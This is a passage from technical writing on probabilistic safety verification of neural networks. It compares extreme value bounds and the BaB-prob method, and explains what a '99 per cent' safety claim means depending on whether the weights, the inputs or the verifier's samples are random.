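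Marzari and colleagues recognise that Wilks's result does not limit the size of the violations, so they add bounds based on extreme value theory, which uses the largest and smallest observations to estimate how far the true extremes may lie beyond them. They claim at least 99 per cent confidence in their results and report certifying perturbations up to 3.62 times larger than worst-case methods could, though part of that gain comes from giving a weaker guarantee. They present the method as a complement to formal verification, for problems on which exact tools reach no result.

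In *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025), the probability comes from the input, which follows a known distribution, while the weights are fixed. The method proves lower and upper bounds on the probability of a safe output. It splits the problem into cases according to whether a neuron's input is negative, which makes that neuron's ReLU linear in each case. It then uses linear bounds to limit each case's contribution to the probability from below and above, and adds up these limits. It keeps splitting until the totals are tight enough to prove that the probability is above or below the required level.

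A claim of "99 per cent" therefore depends on what is random:

| Random quantity | Meaning of "99 per cent" |
|---|---|
| Weights | 99 per cent of sampled networks are safe for every input in T |
| Input | One fixed network gives a safe output for 99 per cent of inputs from the chosen distribution |
| Samples drawn by the verifier | At least 99 per cent of the verifier's runs meet its stated guarantee |

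In the running example, a network with w = 1.37 exceeds the limit for inputs above about 1.095, which make up 2.6 per cent of T. It counts as unsafe in P_safe, but gives a safe output with probability 0.974 for an input drawn uniformly from T. A verifier that tried 100 random inputs would miss the unsafe part in 7.5 per cent of its runs and wrongly report that the network is safe.

A probabilistic verifier could still check each sampled network in the statistical method. If it accepts an unsafe network with probability at most 0.01, it raises the expected estimate of P_safe by at most 0.01, and the user can subtract 0.01 from the final bound. No such correction is possible for sure safety, because a box of weights that the verifier accepts with 99 per cent confidence may still contain an unsafe network.
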